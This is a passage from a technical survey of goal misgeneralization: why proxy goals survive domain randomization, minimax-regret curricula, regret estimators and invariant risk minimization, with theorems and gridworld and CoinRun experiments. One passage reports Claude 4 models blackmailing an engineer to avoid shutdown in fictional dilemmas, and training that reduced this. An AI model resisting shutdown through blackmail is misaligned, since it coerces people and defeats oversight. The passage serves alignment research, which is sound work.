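All the theorems also assume that the reward is the same in every environment. The observer or teacher must know the transition probabilities, although the version Kleine Buening and colleagues used for the simulated robots needs only a simulator of each environment.

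## Training on randomly drawn levels

A designer training an agent stops when the policy earns nearly as much reward as it could, so the agent can still be pursuing a proxy goal if doing so loses only a little reward. An observer inferring a reward can instead keep testing until only one explanation is left.

The standard way to train on varied levels is *domain randomization*, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution and adjusts the policy to raise its average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues count a policy as trained if its average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. They scale rewards to keep every return between 0 and 1, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 allows a shortfall of up to 2% of the largest conceivable return.

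### How a proxy goal passes training

The first theorem assumes that every level is one of two kinds. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than some amount $C$ under the intended goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment.

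The theorem states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy is optimal for the proxy goal in every level, counts as trained, and still loses more than $\beta C$ in deployment. The proof constructs this policy.

1. In each distinguishing level, the policy follows the proxy goal in a way that loses more than $C$. The definition guarantees that such a way exists.
2. In every other level, it follows the proxy goal in any optimal way. The policy can see which level it is in, so these choices fit together into one policy.
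3. In training, it loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels. On the rest it loses at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance.
4. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of levels, so its average loss is above $\beta C$.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes and 90% of deployment mazes, and a mouse that heads for the corner loses more than 0.8 in each maze where the cheese is elsewhere. On average, the mouse loses at most 0.01 in training, which is half the tolerance $\varepsilon = 0.02$, and more than 0.72 in deployment.

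The number of levels doesn't appear in the theorem. A million training mazes would include about 10,000 with the cheese outside the corner, and under the elimination bound for a finite list of goals, one of those mazes is enough to rule out the corner goal. The theorem, by contrast, rules out a wrong goal only if pursuing it reduces average reward enough.

### How large a share is enough

A converse follows from the same arithmetic. If a policy loses more than $C$ on every distinguishing level, its average training loss is more than $\alpha C$. Once $\alpha$ is above $\varepsilon/C$, this loss exceeds the tolerance, and the policy no longer counts as trained. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 and a $C$ of 0.8, the threshold is 2.5%. Between 2% and 2.5%, the outcome depends on how much the policy loses. A policy that earns 0 out of a possible 1 on every distinguishing level fails once $\alpha$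 is above 2%, while one that loses 0.81 on each passes until $\alpha$ is almost 2.5%.

The converse excludes only policies that fail on all the distinguishing levels. A mouse might go to the cheese everywhere except in the bottom-right part of the maze. If it loses 0.8 whenever it goes wrong and distinguishing levels make up 10% of training, it can go wrong in a quarter of them, because $0.1 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.02$, the allowed training loss. Even if every training level is a distinguishing one, it can go wrong in 2.5% of them. If deployment consists mostly of the mazes where it goes wrong, the loss is as bad as before.

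Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for such subsets by testing trained agents in 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. As the share of distinguishing levels in training rose, the proportion of cheese positions for which the agents did well grew gradually, as one would expect from the arithmetic.

One direct way to tighten the requirement is to train longer, which should reduce $\varepsilon$. But in the one task for which they report this, substantially longer training made the agents only slightly more robust. The other direct way is to set a separate standard for rare cases. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes a driving system that must meet two thresholds, one for how well it imitates ordinary driving and one for its probability of collision in a distribution concentrated on hazards. The collision threshold can matter substantially even if hazards are very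 rare on real roads. For the mouse, a separate tolerance of 0.02 on distinguishing levels alone would have the same effect as setting $\alpha$ to 1, but the designer has to know which levels those are.

### CoinRun and the maze experiments

Langosco and colleagues first measured how this share affects a trained network in 2022. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the level. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly instead of at the right-hand end. They then tested each agent on levels with randomly placed coins and counted how often it reached the end without the coin.

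Moving the coin in 2% of training levels made agents far less likely to run past it, and moving it more often helped further. An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin missed the visible one less often than this estimate, so they may not have ignored it entirely.

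A second experiment was less encouraging. During training, the cheese in a maze appeared at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the region's size ranged from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. They probably learned something closer to "go to the upper right, then look for the cheese" than to "go to the corner". Going to the corner fails in most training levels once the region is larger than a single square, but searching the upper right works in all of them, so no training level distinguishes that strategy from the intended goal.

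Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated this experiment with regions up to size 10 and added feedback from a language model. GPT-4 Turbo compared pairs of the agent's runs in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and they trained a reward model on its preferences. The agent then continued training in its original mazes with the new reward. This improved results for seven region sizes, most for size 4, but not for size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner during training.

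In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller shares of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000, in three gridworlds. Besides the mouse with cheese in the corner, they used a mouse whose cheese usually lies on a dish, and a task where the agent collects keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training levels of the third task, so collecting as many as possible is a good strategy. The distinguishing levels have ten keys and only three chests.

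| Task | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that prevented most failures |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | End of the level | 2% (smallest share above zero that they tested) |
| Cheese in the corner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Keys | About 10% |

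Below these shares, the gridworld agents still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing ones, so they had not simply failed to learn. The threshold differed tenfold between two mazes with the same kind of mouse, so the 2% from CoinRun can't be a general rule. The theorem doesn't predict the threshold either, because nobody knows $\varepsilon$ in advance and networks have their own biases.

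### Why skill and goals need different variety

The 100,000 levels in the CoinRun experiment were more than enough for learning to play the game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had trained nine agents on different numbers of CoinRun levels and compared their scores on those levels with their scores on new ones. The gap was substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. When levels always came in the same order, agents learned to complete the first several but learned almost nothing that helped when the order was random.

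New layouts in CoinRun make memorized routes useless, so the agent has to learn to jump and dodge, but they don't separate the coin from the end of the level unless the coin moves. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* similarly distinguishes between varying irrelevant features and adding edge cases. If a network that recognizes forks wasn't trained on any with two or six tines, the fix is to add such forks to the training set and decide how the network should classify them. The corresponding edge cases in CoinRun are levels where the coin is moved away from the end.

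Training on more varied layouts can make a wrong goal more harmful. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires training diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. An agent with those skills can efficiently reach the wrong place in a new level, where an agent without them would tend to get stuck.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) provides a theoretical counterpart to this. It discusses a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent that is robustly capable in an environment must have learned the environment's true causal dynamics. Their proof takes the agent's goal as given, so the agent could still have a goal that matches the training objective only in the training environment. The 2026 paper proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce such an agent.

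Even when training tasks vary in the right way, some behaviours require more of them than others. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) studies agents that must carry out new tasks safely. For a simple class of control problems, it proves that in many cases the best controller can change faster from task to task when it must also withstand disturbances. A learner then needs training tasks that are closer together. If tasks vary along three independent dimensions, for example, halving the distance between them takes eight times as many tasks.

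Their experiments with a simulated quadcopter and a language-model agent for customer management are consistent with this. On the training tasks, a safe teacher was about as easy to imitate as an unsafe one, but the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. These experiments concern safe execution rather than choosing between goals, but they give reason not to treat good performance on new tasks as evidence that training also covered enough tasks for safety.

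### Language models

For language models, the evidence that variety improves skill is clearer than the evidence about goals. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on collections of environments whose answers a program can check, and tested them on 50 environments not used in training. Larger collections consistently gave better results, but more data from one environment was not enough. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), spreading 20,000 coding problems over four kinds of task instead of one improved results on mathematics tests.

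The closest parallel to moving the coin comes from the AI company Anthropic. Its Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They added descriptions of tools to these chats and varied the standing instructions, but left the users' requests unchanged. Harmful behaviour in the dilemmas fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. One interpretation is that the original training had left open whether the desired conduct applied only to chats without tools.

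The content of the responses seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of situations they covered. Training on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the test, with responses that avoided the harmful action, reduced the rate of harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Responses that also explained the model's values reduced it to 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues matched the 1% result with a 28th as much text, using conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour.

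A large experiment at OpenAI also makes it hard to credit variety alone. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations, drawn from twelve domains, that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model scored higher on 44 of 53 independent evaluations than one with the same amount of ordinary training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 evaluations and declined significantly on three. But when the added conversations came only from health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health. Some transfer therefore doesn't require varied domains, though they may increase it.

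Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from later data. In one experiment, Anthropic trained two models on different specifications of their values, then on identical data about cheese preferences. The models then expressed different values on unrelated subjects, such as art and transportation, each in line with its own specification.

Brown and Young found a similar effect in their small maze agents. When the second-stage target shared a colour or shape with the first-stage target, the agents valued its new feature much less than they otherwise would have. This suggests that levels that distinguish the goal from a proxy may teach less once the agent has learned the proxy, although the experiment did not compare early with late variety. Agents trained on a greater number of different features also pursued more kinds of object. In that case, the rewarded object itself had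 changed between stages, and variety broadened the goal instead of narrowing it.

### What sim-to-real theory guarantees

Robotics researchers use domain randomization to prepare a policy for the physical world without training it there. OpenAI, for example, trained a robotic hand entirely in simulation while varying friction and the appearance of objects. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves bounds on the *sim-to-real gap*, the policy's regret in the real world.

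They assume that the real world behaves exactly like one of $M$ simulators, and that the reward is the same in all of them. The agent doesn't know which simulator it is in, but it remembers what has happened so far and can adapt. Training finds the policy with the best average return over all the simulators. Finally, the agent can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average, so no early mistake is permanent. Over $H$ steps, the gap is then at most of the order of

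$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}.$$

Ignoring the logarithmic factor, running the policy 100 times as long increases the total loss only tenfold, so the loss per step falls to a tenth. If every two simulators differ clearly in at least one state and action, the agent can work out which one it is in, and the total loss grows only as a power of $\log H$. Without that condition, for some sets of simulators, every policy has a total loss of at least the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$. If mistakes can be permanent, the total loss can be proportional to $H$.

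For the main step in the proof, suppose some policy loses at most $K$ in every simulator. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average loss is also at most $K$. Losses are never negative, so its loss in any one of the $M$ simulators is at most $M$ times the average, or $MK$. With infinitely many simulators, $1/p$ replaces $M$, where $p$ is the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real world, and the bound gains a term for the remaining difference. If $p$ is 1%, the factor is 100.

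These guarantees don't rule out a proxy goal in CoinRun. If the coin is at the end in every simulator but not in the real world, the real world is not one of the simulators and the theorem doesn't apply. If the simulators do include moved coins, the theorem still covers only the exactly optimal policy. For a policy that is only within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, the same argument gives a bound of $M(K+\varepsilon)$. With returns between 0 and 1, 100 simulators and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, this bound is at least 2, which guarantees nothing because no policy can lose more than 1. Training against an adversary that always picks the worst simulator would reduce the bound to $K+\varepsilon$.

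## Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Domain randomization can leave a wrong goal uncorrected if the goal causes failures only on rare levels, because those failures barely lower the average return. *Minimax regret* training instead minimizes the policy's worst-case regret, which is the largest gap on any level between its return and the best achievable return. A second process, called the adversary, picks the levels where the current policy's regret is highest. The policy trains on those levels until its regret is higher on others, and the adversary then picks those.

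A mouse that always heads for the corner has no regret in mazes where the cheese is in the corner, but high regret in mazes where it is elsewhere. The adversary therefore keeps picking the high-regret mazes, however rare they are among randomly drawn mazes, until the mouse goes for the cheese. The designer doesn't need to know that the corner is the proxy goal, or which mazes expose it.

### A bound for every mix of levels

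Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the intended goal. The policy's regret there is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

and its regret under a distribution $\Lambda$ of levels, $G(\pi;\Lambda)$, is the average of these values. The minimax objective is to make the highest such average as low as possible. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the highest average is simply the regret in the single worst level.

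The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues states that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of this objective's minimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ in deployment. For the proof, take an optimal policy for each level. If the agent can see which level it is in, these combine into one policy with zero regret everywhere, so the minimum is 0. The deployment distribution $\Lambda_D$ is one of those the adversary could have picked, and therefore

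$$G(\pi;\Lambda_D) \le \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) \le 0 + \varepsilon.$$

When training focuses on the levels where the agent does worst, the guarantee doesn't depend on the share of distinguishing levels in training. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, a mouse that loses 0.8 in any one available maze doesn't count as trained. Under domain randomization, it could lose that much in 2.5% of the mazes and still count as trained.

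A given $\varepsilon$ is much harder to reach when it bounds the loss on the worst level instead of the average loss. If one maze makes up a hundred-thousandth of the random draws, domain randomization would have to reduce the average loss to 0.0000002 to guarantee a loss of at most 0.02 in that maze. The theorem shows what a designer gains if training comes close to the minimax objective, but it doesn't show that training will come close.

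Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. If a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every distribution over the levels, it is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on the minimax regret objective. Anyone who wants a policy that stays near-optimal under every distribution is therefore looking for a minimax regret policy, whatever training method they use.

A real adversary won't always find the worst distribution. If it finds one whose regret is within $\delta$ of the worst, the bound becomes $\varepsilon+\delta$, which is useful only if $\delta$ is fairly small. An adversary that never finds a maze with the cheese outside the corner has a $\delta$ of at least 0.8 against the corner mouse, so the bound no longer rules that mouse out.

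The bound also weakens if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the mouse can open only one. A mouse that guesses earns 0.5 on average, while a policy made for the specific level earns 1, so every policy has regret of at least 0.5 in one of the two levels. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes where the mouse can see the cheese, regret there could be zero, but the theorem guarantees only that it is at most $0.5+\varepsilon$. In general, the bound grows by the difference between the lowest achievable worst-case regret and the lowest achievable regret in deployment.

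### Why low return is the wrong target

A simpler adversary would pick the levels with the lowest return. This fails when no policy can earn much on some levels. If walls cut off the cheese, every policy earns 0, so that maze is an optimal choice for this adversary, but the mouse can't learn anything from it. Regret in that maze is 0, so a regret-based adversary ignores it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried both kinds of adversary. In most training mixes where the cheese was usually in the corner, about 80% of the mazes stored by the return-based adversary were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. Mice trained with this adversary did badly even in ordinary mazes.

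### How the algorithms estimate regret

Letting an adversary adapt the training levels goes back to *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Its algorithm, PAIRED, trains a network to generate levels and a second agent, the antagonist, to play them. It estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the first agent's return.

*Prioritized level replay* (PLR) draws levels at random instead of using a network to generate them. It estimates the policy's regret in each level and stores the levels with the highest estimates. In the robust version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, the policy trains only on stored levels. *ACCEL* extends PLR by making small random changes to stored levels and keeping the altered levels whose estimated regret is high. It can produce many variants of a useful level that random drawing found only once.

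These algorithms all need a substitute for the best achievable return, which nobody knows without solving the level. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) examines the common substitutes and proposes a new one, maximised negative advantage. The table also includes learnability, which some researchers use instead of regret.

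| Score | What it measures | Levels it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonist (PAIRED) | Antagonist's return minus the agent's return | Those where both agents fail |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | Highest return so far in the level minus the return the agent's value network predicts | Those where no run has gone well |
| Positive value loss | How far runs exceed the network's predictions, counting shortfalls as zero | Those that are harder than predicted |
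| Learnability | $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate | Those the agent never solves |
| Maximised negative advantage | Highest return the network predicts along a run minus what follows | Those the agent has never solved |

The last column is a particular problem for detecting a wrong goal. Suppose a mouse heads for the corner so reliably that it has never reached the cheese in a certain maze. Its true regret there is close to 1, but the middle three scores are about 0 because its highest return so far is 0, its success rate is 0, and no run has exceeded any prediction. An antagonist could reveal the regret by reaching the cheese, unless training on the same levels has given the antagonist the same proxy goal. Otherwise, the adversary depends on the mouse occasionally finding the cheese by accident.

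*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that learnability gives a score of zero to difficult levels that are solvable but not yet solved. It also describes FARR, a more direct method that trains a separate policy on every level whose regret it needs. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that two other scores, maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss, correlate poorly with learnability, and uses learnability for that reason.

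### The gridworld experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared random and regret-based training in the three tasks from the previous section: cheese in the corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. Each maze is a 13-by-13 grid in which each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent sees the entire maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying distribution from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tested shares of 0% and 100% for comparison.

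The experiments used PLR and ACCEL, each with two estimates of regret. One estimate, which a designer could use in practice, subtracts the agent's current return from the highest return so far in that level. The other subtracts it from the exact best possible return, which could be computed only because the mazes are small. For keys and chests, this meant checking 21,600 orders of collection per level. ACCEL's changes moved walls and starting positions but never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

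Regret-based training prevented failures at lower shares than random training in every task. In the corner task, random training needed a share of about 10%, while all four combinations of algorithm and estimate worked at 1%, and some worked below that. ACCEL with the exact best return was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to one in 100,000.

The stored levels support the explanation the theorem suggests. The adversary picked distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would have, except in the key task when the best returns were estimated.

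Agents that failed under regret-based training were pursuing the proxy, as were those that failed after training on random levels. When they missed the cheese, they tended to reach the corner or the dish. The key task has no clear proxy reward, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted the keys each agent carried. Any keys beyond three are useless in a level with three chests, and the agents with low returns carried more keys.

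Several further experiments tested how far the advantage extends:

- **Longer training.** In the dish task, 1,500 million steps on random levels did not prevent failures at the lowest shares as well as most regret-based methods did in 200 million. Regret-based runs take about twice as long per step of training, because scoring levels requires extra play, but this is a small cost by comparison.
- **A more conspicuous proxy.** The dish appeared in six layers of the agent's input and the cheese in only one. With a single layer for each, even random training was fairly robust. Adding layers for the dish made random training fail much more often but made little difference to regret-based training.
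- **No distinguishing levels at all.** When ACCEL could move the cheese freely, it filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented failures even though the underlying distribution contained none.

The experiment with the dish is encouraging because a designer seldom knows which features a network will learn most easily. The experiment with no distinguishing levels shows that the adversary's ability to build new levels can matter more than the distribution it starts from.

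Regret-based training still failed in some cases. Every method in the main comparison except ACCEL with exact best returns produced agents that pursued the proxy when the share of distinguishing levels fell below some threshold. When there were no distinguishing levels to draw, PLR and the restricted version of ACCEL could not introduce any. Some agents that did well overall still failed at particular cheese positions. The theorem would rule out these failures if training had reached the minimax objective.

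The most serious failure was in the key task, where ACCEL with estimated best returns did worse than random training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high return there by chance. The estimated best return, and therefore the estimated regret, is then too low. ACCEL searches more flexibly than PLR, but here that seems to have led it further away from the distinguishing levels.

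### Better estimates and larger mazes

Mead and colleagues tried to correct this kind of bias with a score called maximised negative advantage. Suppose an agent can expect a return of 0.3 at the start of a run, but happens to reach a position from which it can expect 0.8, after discounting. If the maze has no randomness, another policy could go to that position on purpose. The best return is therefore at least 0.8 and the regret at least 0.5, even if the agent earns nothing afterwards. The score applies this comparison throughout the run, using the value network's predictions.

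They tested it in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the route and the agent must fetch a key. Like distinguishing levels, these mazes make up a small share of those drawn at random. In test mazes that required a key, PLR did extremely poorly with maximum Monte Carlo or positive value loss, and much better with the new score. Their own level generator, which builds each maze while the agent explores it, did better still. Its lead grew when they enlarged the training mazes from 13 squares across to 17 and 21, because random drawing then rarely produced a useful maze. Training with this generator takes about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

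These experiments tested whether an agent learns a rare skill, not whether it gives up a wrong goal. The difference matters because Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. They did this because the value network can overestimate what is possible in unsolvable mazes, but the rule would also discard a maze where a mouse with the proxy goal always misses the cheese.

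### When the worst levels can't improve

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) argues that training can stall even if the adversary measures regret perfectly. In its main example, some levels are T-shaped mazes where the agent must turn left or right without seeing the goal. It earns 1 if it guesses correctly and −1 if it doesn't. Guessing earns 0 on average, so these levels have a regret of 1 that no policy can remove. The other levels are ordinary mazes with a maximum reward of 0.9, so their regret is at most 0.9. The adversary therefore always chooses the T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

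A proxy goal can survive in the same way. A mouse that misses the cheese in every ordinary maze has a regret of at most 0.9 there. If it also guesses with equal probability in the T-mazes, its worst regret is 1. No policy can achieve a lower worst regret, so the mouse satisfies the minimax objective exactly.

After this point, the refinement fixes what the policy does in every sequence of observations that can occur in the levels the adversary has already picked, removes those levels, and starts a new round with the rest. Each round either lowers the worst regret in the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged, since keeping the old policy is always an option. Regret in the earlier levels doesn't change, because the policy's behaviour there is fixed. The rounds continue until the adversary has picked every level. If a later level begins in a way that looks the same as an earlier one, the fixed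 behaviour may still prevent the policy from reaching the lowest possible regret there.

In one experiment, the agent had to choose the one correct lever out of 64. It could see which lever was correct in some levels but not in others, and the reward or penalty was ten times larger when the answer was hidden. Standard regret-based training used the hidden-answer levels almost exclusively. Its agent did no better than chance on them, which is the best possible, but it also failed when the answer was visible. An agent trained with ReMiDi, an algorithm that uses the refinement, did equally well at guessing and always chose the correct lever when it was visible. In a robotics test with similar unavoidable regret, a simulated ant scored 257 at walking with ReMiDi and −50 with standard PLR.

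Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain unavoidable regret, and they acknowledge that stalling has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that common estimates of regret are too inaccurate to select such levels consistently, so better estimates could make stalling more common. ReMiDi also requires computing which sequences of observations could have occurred in earlier levels, which is easy in these small tests but may be impractical elsewhere. The theorems about both versions apply once the agent and the adversary have reached an equilibrium, but training is not guaranteed to reach one.

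### What the bound requires

The designer must be able to generate every level that could occur in deployment, or at least levels that match those in every way that matters to the policy. The reward must also be correct in the generated levels. If it wrongly favours the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, the adversary will train the mouse to go to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume both conditions, and note that a reward function may well be wrong in rare cases, which are the ones the adversary selects.

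Even if the bound holds, it limits only the shortfall from the best possible outcome. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that such a measure can't distinguish an agent that is merely imperfect from one that does harm. Suppose the best achievable return is 1 and an agent's regret is 0.3, so its return is 0.7. The agent is useful if the return without it would be 0.5, but it has made things worse if that return would be 0.9.

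Marklund and colleagues propose measuring harm relative to the return without an agent, and calling it catastrophic as the return falls towards what a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences would produce. A regret bound can rule out harm by this measure only if it is smaller than the gap between the best return and the return without an agent. If the world is already close to the best the agent could achieve, the bound $\varepsilon$ must be very small.

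## How many environments it takes to exclude spurious features

The regret bound covers only levels that the designer can generate. In supervised learning, the designer often has data from only a few sources, such as several hospitals. Each source is an environment, meaning one distribution of data. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in training through a relation that changes between environments. It plays the same role as a proxy goal, and several theorems give the number of environments a learner needs to exclude it.

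### Shape and colour

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a test from images of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time. They coloured the digits red or green. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

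If the two training environments are the same size, colour alone predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. Ordinary training, which minimizes average error over all the data, produced a network that was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% accurate in the test. Arjovsky and colleagues' method was 70.8% accurate in training and 66.9% accurate in the test. For comparison, a network trained on grey images scored about 73% in both.

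Training on whichever environment has the higher error wouldn't help, because colour predicts the correct label 80% of the time even there. More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, minimizing the worst environment's error amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the errors. In any weighted average of these two environments, colour is right between 80% and 90% of the time, and the test environment is outside that range.

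Colour can be identified as spurious because its reliability changes between environments. Someone who sees only the colour should be 80% confident in one environment and 90% confident in the other, so no single estimate is right in both. With only the shape, they should be 75% confident in both.

### Randomizing the colour

A designer who suspects colour can recolour some of the training images at random. If a fraction $r$ of the images have random colours, colour matches the label with an average frequency of

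$$0.85(1-r) + 0.5r = 0.85 - 0.35r.$$

This falls below 75% once $r$ is more than about 29%. A learner that can use only one feature then does better with shape.

Colour can still improve the estimates of a learner that uses both shape and colour. Suppose half of the images have random colours, so that colour matches the label 67.5% of the time. If an image's shape indicates label 1, the best estimate of that label's probability is 86% when the colour agrees and 59% when it doesn't. Without colour, the estimate would be 75% in both cases. Colour stops affecting the best estimate only when it carries no information about the label, which requires randomizing the colour of every image. In this example, shape still determines which label is more likely. But if a digit is hard to read, a small influence from colour can decide the answer.

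Fully randomizing a feature works with a single environment, and a designer can do it for 100 features at once. But the designer must know what the features are and be able to change them without altering anything else.

Keeping the randomized images as a separate environment requires fewer of them than pooling does. Colour then matches the label 50% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other. A rule that has to be right in both can't use colour, as long as there are enough randomized images to reveal the difference. Pooling the images would discard the information about which environment each came from.

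### Invariant prediction

The idea of looking for relations that stay the same comes from causal inference. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) traces it to *invariant causal prediction*, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed in 2016. Suppose several experiments alter various variables but not how the outcome depends on its direct causes. If a statistician predicts the outcome from exactly those causes, the errors have the same distribution in every experiment.

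The method tests every set of variables for this property and keeps only the variables that appear in every set that passes. With a probability the statistician chooses, such as 95%, every variable it keeps is a direct cause. If the experiments differ too little, many sets pass and may share no variable, so the method often keeps nothing.

This approach requires the causes to be among the measured variables, which is rarely true of images, because no single pixel is a cause of the label. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, instead learns a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. With $R^e$ as the average error in environment $e$, the objective is

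$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimizes } R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \text{ over all } \bar w, \text{ for every } e.$$

Under this condition, the same classifier must be the best possible one for the given features in every training environment. A predictor that meets the condition is called an *invariant predictor*. A representation that discards the whole input can also meet it, so the objective is to find the invariant predictor with the lowest total error.

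This problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary training error. The penalty is positive whenever multiplying the network's output by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in some environment. A network that predicts from colour with 85% confidence is overconfident in one training environment and underconfident in the other, so the penalty is positive in both.

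IRM helps only if the spurious feature adds information that the invariant features lack. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) made a version of the coloured digits in which shape fully determines the label, and colour correlates with the label only because of how they selected the images. Ordinary training and IRM did about equally well, and the paper proves that both need similar amounts of data in such cases.

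With noisy labels, IRM did better. But when colour was related to the label noise rather than the label itself, IRM's error was still 45%, compared with 70% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing.

### One more environment than spurious dimensions

The coloured digits have one spurious feature, and two environments were enough to reduce the network's reliance on it. The first theorem for more features concerns linear models. The learner sees $d$ inputs, each of which may mix invariant and spurious features. The outcome is a weighted sum of the invariant features plus independent noise. A representation of *rank* $r$ keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs and discards the other $d-r$ dimensions.

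The proof concerns a wrong predictor that is still the best possible one, given its representation, in every training environment. In each environment, averaging the product of each input and the predictor's error gives a vector with one entry per input. This vector must lie in the $d-r$ dimensions that the representation discards, because if the error were correlated with anything the representation keeps, a different classifier could reduce the error.

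Arjovsky and colleagues say that environments are in *linear general position* if, for every wrong predictor, these vectors span more than $d-r$ dimensions. They can't then all fit into the discarded dimensions, so no wrong predictor passes. Environments almost always meet this condition if there are more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

of them and their covariances have no special structure.

Suppose there are 10 invariant and 100 spurious dimensions, so $d$ is 110. A representation that keeps exactly the invariant features has rank 10, and the formula requires 112 environments. One that keeps only one combination of those features requires 220. Arjovsky and colleagues consider the theorem pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. Ahuja and colleagues extend the theory to outcomes that are polynomials of degree $p$ in the invariant features, but the number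 of environments then grows as $d^p$, which is 12,100 for $p=2$.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a sharper result for classification. In its model, the label is 1 or −1, and every feature has a normal distribution whose mean changes sign with the label. The means and variances of the spurious features change between environments, but those of the invariant features don't. If there are more environments than spurious dimensions, every linear predictor that meets the IRM condition ignores the spurious features, apart from degenerate cases.

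With 100 or fewer environments, IRM selects a predictor that uses spurious features. To see how, suppose there are two spurious features, colour and background, each with variance 1. Their means for label 1 are as follows.

| Environment | Colour | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 |
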